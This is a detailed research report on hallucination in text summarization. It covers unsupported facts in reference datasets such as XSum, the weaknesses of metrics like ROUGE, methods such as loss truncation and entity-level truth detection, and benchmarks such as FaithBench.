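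An article's opening sentence often tells the reader who, where and when, and the rest of the article is written for someone who has read it. Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022) give a typical example from a cycling report in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*. The reference summary says that Katie Archibald won gold in the omnium at the European Track Championships in Paris. The source text calls the rider "Archibald" and gives the runners-up, but it doesn't mention her first name, the omnium, the championships or Paris.

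All of these facts were in the article on the BBC's website. They became "extrinsic" when the dataset's builders cut them out of the source. The 76.9% figure therefore measures how often a news story's first sentence contains something that the rest doesn't repeat, which makes it a poor estimate of how often people add things when they summarise.

About 36% of the words in XSum's references don't appear in the document, compared with 17% for datasets built from CNN and the Daily Mail. This is a warning sign that the references may add facts, because a count of new words can't distinguish a new fact, such as an added "Paris", from a paraphrase. Narayan and colleagues took the figure as evidence that the references rephrase their articles, and some of them do.

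Guo and colleagues add that introductions and website highlights are partly meant to attract readers, and that some exaggerate. They think a model trained on these texts learns "pitch generation".

### How many of the additions were true?

The 2020 study can't show whether the references' additions are true, because Maynez and colleagues left the references out of the second round as "presumably factual". That is a sensible guess about BBC journalists, but nobody checked it. The paper's description elsewhere of these additions as true or valid is also an assumption. The study therefore has no human figure for truth to compare with the models' figures.

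Annotators judged few of the models' hallucinated summaries to be factual. BERTS2S hallucinated in 73.1% of its summaries, and 10.7% of those were judged factual, or 7.8% of all its summaries. For PTGEN, 3.5% of the hallucinated summaries were judged factual. Maynez and colleagues attribute the difference to BERT's pretraining, which gave BERTS2S some background knowledge.

The paper's best-known claim is that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The appendix supports this for the four models together. Their extrinsic hallucination rates add up to 267.0 percentage points, of which 17.2 were factual, so 93.6% of the total was not. The paper also makes the claim about BERTS2S alone, which is slightly too strong because 6.6 of that model's 64.1 points were factual, leaving 89.7% that were not.

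The word "erroneous" is a bigger problem, because it covers any summary that even one annotator declined to call factual, and one false detail was enough to disqualify a summary. So the figure means that about nine in ten summaries with additions failed this strict test, not that nine in ten additions were false. Cao and colleagues later judged additions one at a time and found that much more of the added content was true.

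### Other datasets have the same problem

XSum is an extreme case, but auditors have found unsupported content in nearly every kind of reference text they have looked at.

In *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021) sorted by hand 200 references from each of three news datasets: XSum; CNN/DailyMail, whose references are the bullet-point highlights from the two news sites; and Gigaword, which pairs short news passages with headlines. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) classified another 300 Gigaword headlines. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rate 100 references each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail as faithful or not.

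In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) examined WikiBio, which pairs tables of facts about people with sentences from their Wikipedia biographies. In *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) read 50 descriptions of statistical charts.

For *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had two linguists judge 200 human replies from each of three conversation datasets. In these datasets, crowdworkers chat about a topic while looking at a relevant passage, such as an extract from Wikipedia.

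| Dataset | Audit | Not fully supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| XSum | Maynez and colleagues | 76.9% |
| XSum | Zhang and colleagues | 63% of ratings |
| XSum | Tejaswin and colleagues | About 55% |
| Gigaword | Tejaswin and colleagues | 44.5% |
| Gigaword | Kang and Hashimoto | 35% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Tejaswin and colleagues | 18% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Zhang and colleagues | 16% of ratings |
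| WikiBio | Dhingra and colleagues | 62% |
| Chart descriptions | Obaid ul Islam and colleagues | 40% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (chat) | Dziri and colleagues | 62.0% |
| CMU-DoG (chat about films) | Dziri and colleagues | 66.5% |
| TopicalChat (chat) | Dziri and colleagues | 63.9% |

These audits used different tests, so small differences between rows mean little. Tejaswin and colleagues looked for missing names, facts and concepts but didn't mark individual words, which may explain their lower figure for XSum. The gap between XSum and CNN/DailyMail is too large to be explained by differences in the tests. CNN and the Daily Mail published their highlights alongside the full article, so the dataset's builders didn't need to remove facts from the source.

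Some of the unsupported text is junk unrelated to the source. One Gigaword passage reports a rugby match between the United States and Uruguay, but its reference headline is "London testing, please ignore." Some CNN/DailyMail references end with links or teasers for other articles, according to *Averaging Bias* (2026).

The chat figures need the most care to interpret, because Dziri and colleagues counted a reply as hallucinated if it contained anything the passage didn't support, including opinions and personal experience. Such disclosures made up between 51% and 62% of the hallucinations in the three datasets. When a crowdworker mentions a favourite Harry Potter film in a chat about time travel, there is nothing to fact-check. The passage was there to inform a friendly conversation, and people normally share opinions and experiences in those.

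The WikiBio figure is also uncertain. Three workers judged each reference by majority vote, but their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.30) because they differed over what a reader could reasonably infer from a table.

### What happens when such texts are the standard for scoring

Researchers usually scored summaries automatically by comparing them with a reference summary. The most common score, ROUGE, counts shared words and word sequences. Such comparisons work badly if the reference contains facts that the source lacks, because a faithful summary can't match those facts except by luck.

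A summary can get basic facts wrong and still receive a fairly high ROUGE score. For the London election article, PTGEN's summary changed Zac Goldsmith to "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and said he had already become mayor. It scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, the single-word version, compared with 66.7 for BERTS2S's error-free sentence.

Maynez and colleagues tested several automatic scores against their annotators' judgments. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match exactly.

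| Score | How it works | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Counts words shared with the reference | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | Compares word meanings with the reference | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | Checks whether the article answers questions drawn from the summary | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Entailment | Estimates whether the article implies the summary | 0.431 | 0.264 |

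Entailment did best, and it doesn't use the reference summary. The question-answering score doesn't either, but its questions were often too easy to catch errors. For example, one model wrote that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The automatically generated question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the article gave the same answer as the summary, coal.

A correlation of 0.431 is still only moderate. The entailment classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences, not whole articles, and it labelled 20.0% of the references as contradicting their articles, while the annotators found intrinsic hallucinations in 7.4%. A model could also pass every time by copying the article's first sentence. The classifier was useful despite these flaws. When Maynez and colleagues used it to pick the best of the four models' summaries for each article, 31.5% of the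 chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BERTS2S alone. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, so the more faithful system was worse by the usual measure.

Dhingra and colleagues show the same conflict with a table about the musician Michael Dahlquist. The reference describes Dahlquist as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, a band that isn't in the table. They wrote candidate texts and scored them with BLEU, another measure of overlap with the reference. A text that put Dahlquist in "the California band Grateful Dead" scored 0.79, while one that called Dahlquist a drummer from Seattle, which the table supports, scored 0.73. Their own metric, PARENT, also gives credit for words that the table supports and discounts reference words that it doesn't. With PARENT, the false text scored 0.76 and the correct one 0.84.

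On XSum, reference-based scores could be misleading about faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues ranked systems by ROUGE and by human ratings of faithfulness, and found a correlation of −0.27 (Kendall's tau), meaning that systems with higher ROUGE scores tended to be less faithful. On CNN/DailyMail, which has cleaner references, the correlation was 0.54.

### How models learn to add things

References are also the training data, and standard training pushes a model to add details about as often as its references do. To see why, suppose that a share *q* of headlines include a detail the source lacks, such as the day of the week, and that nothing in the source indicates which headlines will. If the model adds such a detail with probability *p*, its average loss on that choice is

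−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*).

The loss is lowest when *p* = *q*. If 35% of the references add a day, the model that scores best in training will also add one 35% of the time. A model that never adds a day has *p* = 0, and its loss is infinite. Kang and Hashimoto stress that the usual loss has no upper limit, so giving even a few bad references almost no probability can make it very large.

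One of their examples is a headline saying that Microsoft made an upgrade available to businesses on Thursday, for a passage that gives no day. The journalist presumably knew the day. A model trained to write such headlines also has to supply one, but with nothing in the passage to go on, it can only guess among the days that are common in headlines. Training on references that add true details can therefore lead a model to add false ones.

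Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, found that many plain-language summaries from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, include the sentence "The evidence is current to", followed by a date that the source text doesn't give. Models trained on these summaries reproduced the sentence with wrong dates.

An experiment by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues gives stronger evidence than these examples that training on unsupported content causes models to hallucinate. They took Autochart, a dataset of chart descriptions with no unsupported content, and made a second version by inserting sentences made up by GPT-2, an older language model. They then trained the same model on each version and read 50 outputs from each. The model trained on the clean version produced no hallucinations, while the one trained on the contaminated version produced 27.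 The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, but its size may not carry over to real datasets, because the inserted text was cruder than anything a journalist would write and also made 43 of the 50 outputs repetitive.

The references don't fully explain unsupported content in model output, because models can produce more of it than the references contain. In Dziri and colleagues' study, 62.0% of the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia contained unsupported content, compared with 81.2% of replies from GPT-2 trained on that dataset. The rate was 36.0% for CTRL, a model trained to stick to the passage, largely because it copied from the passage. The linguists classed 42.0% of CTRL's replies as uncooperative, meaning faithful to the passage but a poor fit for the conversation.

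### Cleaning the data

If bad references cause additions, one remedy is to remove their unsupported sentences. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used an entailment classifier to check every sentence of their chart descriptions, and deleted those that the chart's data didn't seem to support. Hallucinated outputs fell from 18 in 50 to 4 in 50. In a separate survey, readers found outside information 17% of the time, down from 38%.

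The filter handled only 69 of 100 sampled summaries correctly. It also deleted sentences without replacing them, so the model learned to write shorter summaries, and 28% of them were a single sentence long. Readers rated the new summaries slightly less informative (3.60 against 3.80 out of 5), though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Kang and Hashimoto proposed a method that needs no classifier, called loss truncation. It relies on the idea that a model finds unsupported references hard to predict. In their Gigaword sample, headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for headlines that followed from the passage. The method has these steps:

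1. Train on all the data for a while, so that the losses become informative.
2. Keep a running estimate of the loss that separates the worst fraction *c* of examples from the rest.
3. Carry on training, but ignore every example above that line.

There is some theory behind this. Let TV be the total variation distance between the model's texts and the references, which is 0 if nobody could tell them apart and 1 if a perfect judge always could. Ordinary training guarantees only that TV² ≤ ½ KL(*p*_ref ‖ *p̂*), where *p*_ref is the distribution of references, *p̂* is the model, and KL measures how much the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible. A few impossible references make KL infinite and the guarantee worthless. If *p*_t is what remains of the references after dropping a fraction *c*, then

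TV² ≤ ½ KL(*p*_t ‖ *p̂*) + 2*c* + *c*².

The right-hand side stays finite even if the model gives the dropped references zero probability. But TV can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when *c* is below about 0.41. Kang and Hashimoto set *c* to 0.6 in their headline experiment, a value at which the bound guarantees nothing, so support for the method there has to come from the results.

Crowdworkers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Headlines generated with loss truncation scored 3.79, human-written ones 3.63, and those from the best conventional method 3.51. Kang and Hashimoto call this "factual accuracy", but the question was about the article, so the ratings measured what this report calls faithfulness. The model could outscore the journalists because their headlines lost marks for facts the article didn't contain. The 3.79 came from combining truncation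 with a further step that kept only outputs to which the model gave a high probability. This step made the headlines much less varied, and the published ratings don't separate its effect from that of truncation.

Flores and Cohan then tried loss truncation on five datasets, including MedEasi and ASSET, which are for text simplification. They compared it with deleting reference sentences that named something missing from the source, and with deleting every example that contained such a sentence. They counted an output as hallucinated if it contained a name, date or number that wasn't in the source.

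| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Sentences deleted | Examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3% | 42.7% | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| MedEasi | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| ASSET | 17.0% | 14.2% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1% | 58.8% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| XSum | 76.9% | 72.6% | 70.0% | 69.3% |

(It is a coincidence that the XSum figure for ordinary training equals the annotators' figure for the references in 2020.)

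Loss truncation helped in every case, but only slightly on XSum. Flores and Cohan found that the losses of supported and unsupported references overlap too much for any cut-off to separate the two. On XSum, the unsupported names were, if anything, slightly easier for the model to predict than the supported ones.

Deleting examples did little better there, although it removed 46% of the training set. One likely reason is that Flores and Cohan started with a model already trained on the full, uncleaned XSum. Further training on cleaned data had to undo the model's tendency to add unsupported content, which is harder than preventing it. Their measure also can't distinguish true additions from false ones, so it would understate the benefit of a method that removed only the false ones.

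Guo and colleagues combined three consistency checkers to filter XSum, CNN/DailyMail and a newer BBC dataset. They report that models trained on the filtered data improved in nearly every aspect of quality, not only consistency.

### Better references, or none

Large language models made much of the cleaning of reference summaries unnecessary, because they could summarise without learning from them. Zhang and colleagues tested Instruct Davinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. When they gave it XSum articles and asked only for a one-sentence summary of each, it scored 0.97 for faithfulness. Two leading models trained on XSum scored 0.57 and 0.58, and XSum's reference summaries scored 0.37.

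They then put five XSum articles with their references into the prompt as examples. Instruct Davinci's faithfulness dropped from 0.97 to 0.77, while its coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83 out of 5. Since the model was the same in both cases, this is good evidence that the references caused the drop. Five examples were enough for the model to imitate both the polish of a BBC introduction and the addition of facts that aren't in the article.

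To get a fairer human comparison, Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers $4 an article to write summaries of about 50 words. For XSum, the writers saw the full article, including the opening sentence. Raters gave the writers' summaries 0.93 for faithfulness, against 0.98 for Instruct Davinci and an average of 0.64 for the two datasets' original references. The sample was only 100 summaries, but it is a much better guide than XSum to how people summarise when asked to. They do sometimes go beyond the source, but much less often than the three-quarters of the time that XSum would suggest.

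In side-by-side comparisons, annotators liked the freelancers' and the model's summaries about equally, though individual tastes varied a lot. The new references also fixed the scoring problem, at least in a first test. On XSum, ROUGE scores computed against them rose with human ratings of faithfulness, whereas previously the scores had fallen as those ratings rose.

Some later researchers keep reference-based scoring but use a language model to write the references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) does this because such summaries are quick to produce and better than text scraped from news sites. The scores then depend on how the chosen model writes summaries.

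Others have dropped the reference summary and have people judge each summary directly against its source. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several such datasets, built because their creators no longer trusted the "ground truth" summaries. In *FaithBench* (2024), for example, annotators select any words in a language model's summary that the source passage doesn't support. XSum is still used, however. According to FaithBench, 27% of the material in a hallucination leaderboard run by the company Vectara came from the XSum data that Maynez and colleagues had annotated.

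## How much of what models add is true, and can it be detected?

Cao and colleagues found that about half of the names, places, dates and numbers that BART, a leading summarisation model of the early 2020s, added to its summaries were true. They judged each addition separately, whereas the much lower figure of roughly one in ten came from judging whole summaries by older models. Detecting which additions are true has proved harder than counting them. A program can find most unsupported names by searching the article for them, but deciding whether they are true takes knowledge from elsewhere. Language models often have that knowledge, but it makes them more likely to miss that a true addition is not in the article.

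### Judging additions one at a time

BART was first trained to repair damaged text and could then be trained further for a particular task. Cao and colleagues took a version trained on XSum and collected its summaries of 800 test articles. These contained 2,838 *entities* (names, places, dates and numbers). They focused on entities because a one-sentence summary can't make its main point without them, and because models often get them wrong.

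Two of the authors and three graduate students labelled the entities. They first checked whether the article supported each one. If it didn't, they used sources such as Wikipedia and Google Search to find out whether it was true.

| Label | Entities | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1,921 | 67.69% | "Edinburgh Zoo", in a story about the zoo's giant panda |
| True addition | 441 | 15.54% | A "Cardiff" park, when the article named the park but not the city |
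| False addition | 421 | 14.83% | The "Waverley cafe" as the scene of the 2014 siege in Sydney |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 55 | 1.94% | The "Swansea Bay Power Station", when Swansea was a victim's home city |

The same model produced the summary that expanded "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Of the 862 additions, 441 (51%) were true. Cao and colleagues describe this as more than half of the hallucinated entities, which is correct only if the 55 intrinsic cases are excluded, as they were in the paper's experiments. Including them lowers the share to 48%.

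Additions that nobody could verify counted as false, so the share that is true may be slightly higher than reported. Agreement between annotators was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 on a sample of 800 entities. The main limitation is that the count covers only entities, so it misses any event, cause or motive that a summary invents without naming anyone or anything.

### Half, or one in ten?

Maynez and colleagues found that, even for their best model, only about a tenth of the summaries with extrinsic hallucinations were factual. The two results conflict less than they seem to.

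Much of the gap probably comes from judging whole summaries instead of single entities. If each added detail independently has an even chance of being true, a summary with one addition has a 50% chance of being entirely true, a summary with two has a 25% chance, and a summary with three has a 12.5% chance. Maynez and colleagues' annotators also marked unsupported words of every kind, so a summary could fail for more reasons. When a summary missed the point of its article, they often marked all of it, according to Cao and colleagues, so a correct detail in it, such as a city, did not improve the score.

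The two studies also used different models. Like BERTS2S, which had the most true additions in the 2020 study, BART was trained on a large amount of general text before it was trained on XSum, and this background knowledge probably helped. It's impossible to say how much, because neither team tested the other's models.

Two other differences matter less. In 2020 a summary counted as factual only if all three annotators judged it factual, but they agreed so closely that this rule can't have rejected many true summaries. The older models' summaries also misrepresented the articles more often, and one such error could make a summary false even if everything it added was correct.

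The entity figure is therefore better for judging whether a particular added name or date is right. The older figure is more relevant to deciding whether to trust an entire summary, although it describes obsolete models.

### Telling true additions from false ones

Cao and colleagues based their detector on the idea that an article usually contains clues to a true addition but not to a false one. For example, an article that mentions a "Mr Juncker" addressing the European Parliament makes the name "Jean-Claude Juncker" much more likely, even though it never gives his first name.

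The detector compares two probabilities. Let *e* be an entity made up of the word pieces *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, let *c* be the rest of the summary with the entity blanked out, and let *S* be the source article. The *prior* is the probability that a model fills the blank with *e* without seeing the article:

*p*_prior(*e*) = ∏ₜ *P*(*e*ₜ | *e*₁, …, *e*ₜ₋₁, *c*)

The *posterior* is the probability that a model fills it with *e* when it can also read the article:

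*p*_post(*e*) = ∏ₜ *P*(*e*ₜ | *e*₁, …, *e*ₜ₋₁, *c*, *S*)

Cao and colleagues used the released version of BART for the prior. They trained another version on XSum for the posterior, giving it each article and its reference summary with one entity blanked out, which the model had to restore.

Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that the name has three pieces, and compare the correct name with a false one.

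| Name in the summary | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Jean-Claude Juncker | 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.162 | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.838 |
| Jean-Paul Juncker | 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.001 | 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.016 |

Reading the article raises the probability of the correct name to 0.838. The false name also becomes more likely but remains very improbable. In the real data, the average posterior was 0.763 for supported entities, 0.599 for true additions and 0.133 for false ones.

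The detector also records whether the entity appears in the article. It then treats these three values as coordinates and finds the 20 labelled entities closest to the new entity, a method called *k-nearest neighbours*. If 18 of the 20 neighbours of "Jean-Claude Juncker" were labelled true, the detector would classify the name as true. A second classifier uses the same three values to predict whether the article supports the entity.

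Cao and colleagues compared the detector with two simpler methods. One treats any entity that doesn't appear in the article as both unsupported and false. The other, adapted from work by Katja Filippova, does so only if the entity's prior is also higher than its posterior.

| Method | Accuracy on support | Accuracy on truth |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 92.93% | 81.25% |
| Overlap plus prior and posterior | 74.18% | 84.54% |
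| Cao and colleagues' detector | 93.09% | 90.95% |

The detector is barely better than searching the article at judging whether an entity is supported. It is clearly better than the alternatives at judging whether an entity is true, but its score of 90.95% is less impressive than it sounds. About 85% of the labelled entities were true, counting both supported entities and true additions, so a program that called every entity true would score about 85% on a test set with the same mix.

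Most of the improvement comes from the posterior. Without it, accuracy on truth fell to 85.69%, barely above what that program would score. Removing the prior lowered the F1 score only slightly, from 81.82 to 80.12. The detector therefore mostly measures how predictable an entity is from the article, and hardly uses the change between prior and posterior that motivated the design.

The results look worse when the detector has to sort entities into all three classes. Precision is the share of its labels that are correct, and recall is the share of each class that it finds.

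| Class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 97.88% | 92.38% |
| True addition | 60.84% | 84.87% |
| False addition | 71.43% | 56.18% |

The detector mislabelled about 39% of the entities it marked as true additions. Some of these mistakes are fairly harmless because the entities were supported by the article and so were also true. But the published figures imply that roughly a quarter of the entities given this label were false. The detector also missed 44% of all false additions. An editor who used it to keep the true additions and delete the rest would still publish many errors.

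Cao and colleagues also used the detector to score whole summaries, giving each one the score of its least trustworthy entity. These scores correlated with human judgments of factuality at 0.183 and 0.268 on two sets of XSum summaries. Both correlations were higher than those of the other automatic scores compared, but the abstract's description of the correlation as strong is an overstatement.

The detector does not look facts up, so a true but obscure fact can get a low probability and a common misconception a high one. It would also tend to favour people who held office when the training articles appeared, since it has no newer information.

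### Training a model to drop only the false additions

Methods that filter out unsupported content, such as those in the previous section, discourage true and false additions alike. Cao and colleagues instead used their detector to penalise only the additions that it judged false. They did this with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from numerical rewards. The detector first labelled every entity in XSum's reference summaries, and each word *w* then received the reward

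*R*(*w*) = −*r* if *w* belongs to an entity that the detector calls false, and *p*(*w*) otherwise,

where *r* is a fixed penalty and *p*(*w*) is the probability that an ordinarily trained model gives the word.

Many of the labels that marked BBC journalists' facts as false were presumably wrong. These errors matter less for training than for fact-checking, because the penalty still discourages the model from guessing at details that nothing in the article helps to predict.

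Cao and colleagues compared the result with ordinary training and with loss truncation, Kang and Hashimoto's method of ignoring the references that are hardest for a model to predict.

| Training method | ROUGE-1 | Entities not in the article | Entities judged true | Entities judged to be true additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.1 | 42.0% | 82.8% | 21.4% |
| Loss truncation, dropping 70% | 42.7 | 40.6% | 84.1% | 20.7% |
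| Penalty of 2 | 44.6 | 37.2% | 90.1% | 24.0% |
| Penalty of 4 | 43.0 | 32.8% | 92.5% | 22.4% |

With a penalty of 2, the share of entities judged false fell from 17.2% to 9.9%, while the share judged to be true additions rose slightly, as should happen with a selective method. But the detector that set the rewards also made the judgments in the last two columns, so the model may partly have learned to produce entities that the detector rates well. Two independent faithfulness tests, which don't measure whether additions are true, also improved, one from 34.6 to 37.3 and the other from 25.9 to 26.5.

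Another experiment provides a better check on the detector. Cao and colleagues trained BART on 50,000 XSum examples whose reference summaries named something missing from the article. The resulting model's summaries contained 7,358 entities that were absent from the article but that the detector judged true. The journalists' reference summaries contained 50.5% of these, compared with 12.7% of the entities that the detector judged false. This gap suggests that the detector can distinguish true additions from false ones to some extent, but 50.5% is not an estimate of its accuracy, because a true addition need not match what the journalist chose to mention.

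### Where the true additions came from

BART could have learned facts such as Juncker's first name from its original training text or from other BBC articles in XSum. To find out, Cao and colleagues trained a second gap-filling model on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to each true addition:

σ(*e*) = log [*P*_XSum(*e*) / *P*_CNN/DM(*e*)]

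A large σ means that the model trained on XSum gave the entity a much higher probability than the other model did. At σ = 5, the probability was about 148 times as high, if the logarithm is natural. Many true additions had a high probability under the XSum model and a very low one under the other.

This could have a simpler explanation. References in the CNN and Daily Mail data rarely go beyond the article, so a model trained on them learns to fill gaps with names from the article. The model might encode who Juncker is and still give his full name a low probability.

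Cao and colleagues therefore also took each article whose summary contained a true addition, searched both training sets for the ten most similar articles, and counted how often the added entity appeared in them. Entities with σ of at least 5 appeared an average of 2.19 times in the XSum articles and 0.77 times in those from the other set. For entities with σ of 0 or less, the averages were 2.85 and 2.46. This supports the view that BART learned many of its true additions from XSum, though the test can't rule out that the same facts were already in BART's original training text.

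Such knowledge is useful when the summaries cover the same places and politicians as the training articles. If a model added as many details about a subject those articles didn't cover, fewer of them would probably be true.

### Looking facts up in a database

A true addition is easier to trust if its source is recorded. In *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022) used Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links between entities. They looked for links from entities in an article to entities that appear only in its reference summary.

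One of their articles reports a fire at Plasgran in Wimblington. The reference summary places it at a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire, although the article mentions neither the county nor what Plasgran makes. Wikidata links Wimblington to Cambridgeshire and Plasgran to plastic recycling. A summarisation model put the fire at "a recycling centre in Oxfordshire", and the researchers' system changed this to a plastic recycling centre in Cambridgeshire.

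In XSum, 59.9% of the places named in the reference summaries don't appear in the article. Just under a third of these are one link away from something the article mentions. Following two or three links found almost no more of them, even though going from one link to two raised the average number of facts per article from 790 to 5,365.

A link doesn't prove that an addition is true. With 790 facts available for each article, some will link to a place named in the summary by coincidence, and even a correct fact may have nothing to do with the story. The database also leaves out many true facts, so a missing link doesn't prove that an addition is false. Some of the facts it does contain are newer than the articles. Dong and colleagues note that Wikidata linked the US presidency to Joe Biden, who was not president when researchers built these datasets.

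Simply adding the facts to the end of the article gave a small improvement. It raised the ROUGE-1 score from 43.67 to 44.83, but adding random words raised it to 44.40, so most of the gain had nothing to do with knowledge. The researchers' main method was to correct a finished summary:

1. A summarisation model, T5, writes a draft.
2. Another program finds the entities in the draft and blanks them out.
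3. A model with a memory of database facts reads the article and fills in the blanks.

Among places that the article didn't mention, the share matching the reference summary rose from 68.7% to 73.4% after correction. This measure can miss corrections that are true but differ from the reference, such as "New York City" where the reference has "Manhattan". Dong and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare entities before and after correction. The raters preferred the new entity in 26.7% of 288 judgments, preferred the old one in 22.3%, and considered both wrong in 31.3%.

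The method made results worse for other kinds of entity. Among organisations that the article didn't mention, the share matching the reference fell from 66.8% to 50.1%, and among people it fell from 80.0% to 76.1%. Wikidata usually records a village's county, which rarely changes, but it covers people and organisations less consistently.

The corrections also slightly lowered two faithfulness scores, one from 73.85 to 73.15 and the other from 22.84 to 21.32. Dong and colleagues suggest that such scores are lower for summaries that use outside knowledge, even when that knowledge makes them more accurate. That is plausible, but the second score fell by exactly as much when a model without the database made the corrections.

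### "Benign" hallucinations in newer models

Most of the models discussed so far learned to summarise from XSum, but later chatbots, which didn't need that training, also add unsupported content. For *FaithBench* (2024), annotators examined summaries by ten of these chatbots. They could label a passage "benign" if it was clearly a hallucination but was supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic, and a reader would find it acceptable or welcome. For example, one summary describes *Finding Dory* as a film, while the source names its directors and screenwriters but doesn't say what it is.

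The other labels are "unwanted" and "questionable", which is for cases where people could reasonably disagree about whether there is a hallucination. A summary takes the worst label that any part of it receives, and "questionable" counts as worse than "benign". The ranking of the models depends on which labels count as errors.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Benign as well |
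|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.34% (1st) | 52.46% (1st) | 65.57% (joint 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.26% (2nd) | 54.10% (2nd) | 62.30% (1st) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.54% (3rd) | 55.74% (3rd) | 67.21% (4th) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.18% (4th) | 62.30% (5th) | 83.61% (joint 7th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.46% (5th) | 59.02% (4th) | 65.57% (joint 2nd) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from fourth to joint seventh of the ten models when benign hallucinations count as errors, because the worst hallucination in 21.31% of its summaries was benign. These were unsupported additions that the annotators didn't mind.

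The published percentages are consistent with only 61 summaries per model, so 21.31% is 13 summaries. Third and fourth place in the column for unwanted hallucinations differ by one summary.

The benign label is also subjective. Annotator agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.748 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones, and 0.679 when the consistent group also included benign cases. Adding "questionable" as a third group lowered it to 0.58. These scores were calculated after the annotators discussed their disagreements. Before that, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

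Some of the examples don't fit the definitions. By definition, an unwanted addition is not factual. One source reports 77,984 confirmed cases in China and elsewhere as of 22 February 2020, without naming an illness, and a summary calls them cases of "the disease". The annotators labelled this addition unwanted, although the source was plainly about COVID-19. The guidelines also label as "benign" a summary that turns "I ate a lot for lunch" into "Overeating causes obesity", which may be true but doesn't summarize the sentence.

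The percentages don't show how often these models hallucinate in ordinary use. The researchers chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, and some of the passages were designed to trick models, for instance by combining facts about two people in the same profession. They also mostly tested the smallest current model from each developer.

Half of the annotators had published research on hallucination, but the project came from Vectara, which makes a hallucination detector and runs a hallucination leaderboard. Vectara therefore has a commercial interest in showing that detection is difficult and that its leaderboard is sound. Its best detector did not do especially well, scoring 55.68% in a test where guessing would score 50%, behind GPT-4 Turbo at 57.65%. Low scores are unsurprising because the sample consisted of cases on which several of these detectors had already disagreed.

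Across all ten models, about 13% of the summaries with any marked passages contained only benign ones. This is close to the one in ten found in the 2020 study, although these models were much better. The sample was unusually hard, so the match may be a coincidence. But both studies judge each summary as a whole, so one bad detail outweighs any number of good ones.

### Why language models overlook true additions

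A language model can also detect hallucinations by comparing a summary with its source and listing whatever the source doesn't support. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested four large models on 1,265 summaries in which they had described every error they could find. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 score of 0.67.

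The researchers then read 150 errors that each model had missed. For all four models, the most common kind was a true addition. In one example, the source says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names it as Ryugu. The source doesn't mention the name, so the models should have reported it.

Two tests suggest that the models missed such details because they had already learned that the details were true. In the first, people wrote a question to which the added detail was the answer, and the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to that answer. For most true additions, it was close to 1. In the second, people replaced each true detail with a similar but false one, for example by moving a protest from London to another British city. The source supported the false details no better than the true ones, but the model caught 88.1% of the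 false ones.

Some of that improvement could be luck, because the researchers picked details that the model had missed on one attempt and might have caught on another. But luck is unlikely to explain most of it, because even with the best prompting method, the four models found only 57% of all errors on average, well below 88.1%.

A model's judgement of whether the source supports a claim therefore partly reflects whether the claim is true. Such a model will underestimate how much a summariser adds, particularly on well-known subjects. This matters less to anyone who cares only about truth, since the additions it misses are mostly correct.

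The models also reported errors that weren't there. They sometimes marked a claim as unsupported when it followed from the source, and they flagged details missing from the summary, although their instructions were to check only what it contained.

People also overlook unsupported details. Peisakhovsky and colleagues took 500 summaries labelled consistent with their sources in an earlier dataset, had a language model suggest possible errors, and checked the suggestions by hand. They found errors in 128 of the summaries.

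### Checking against both the source and the world

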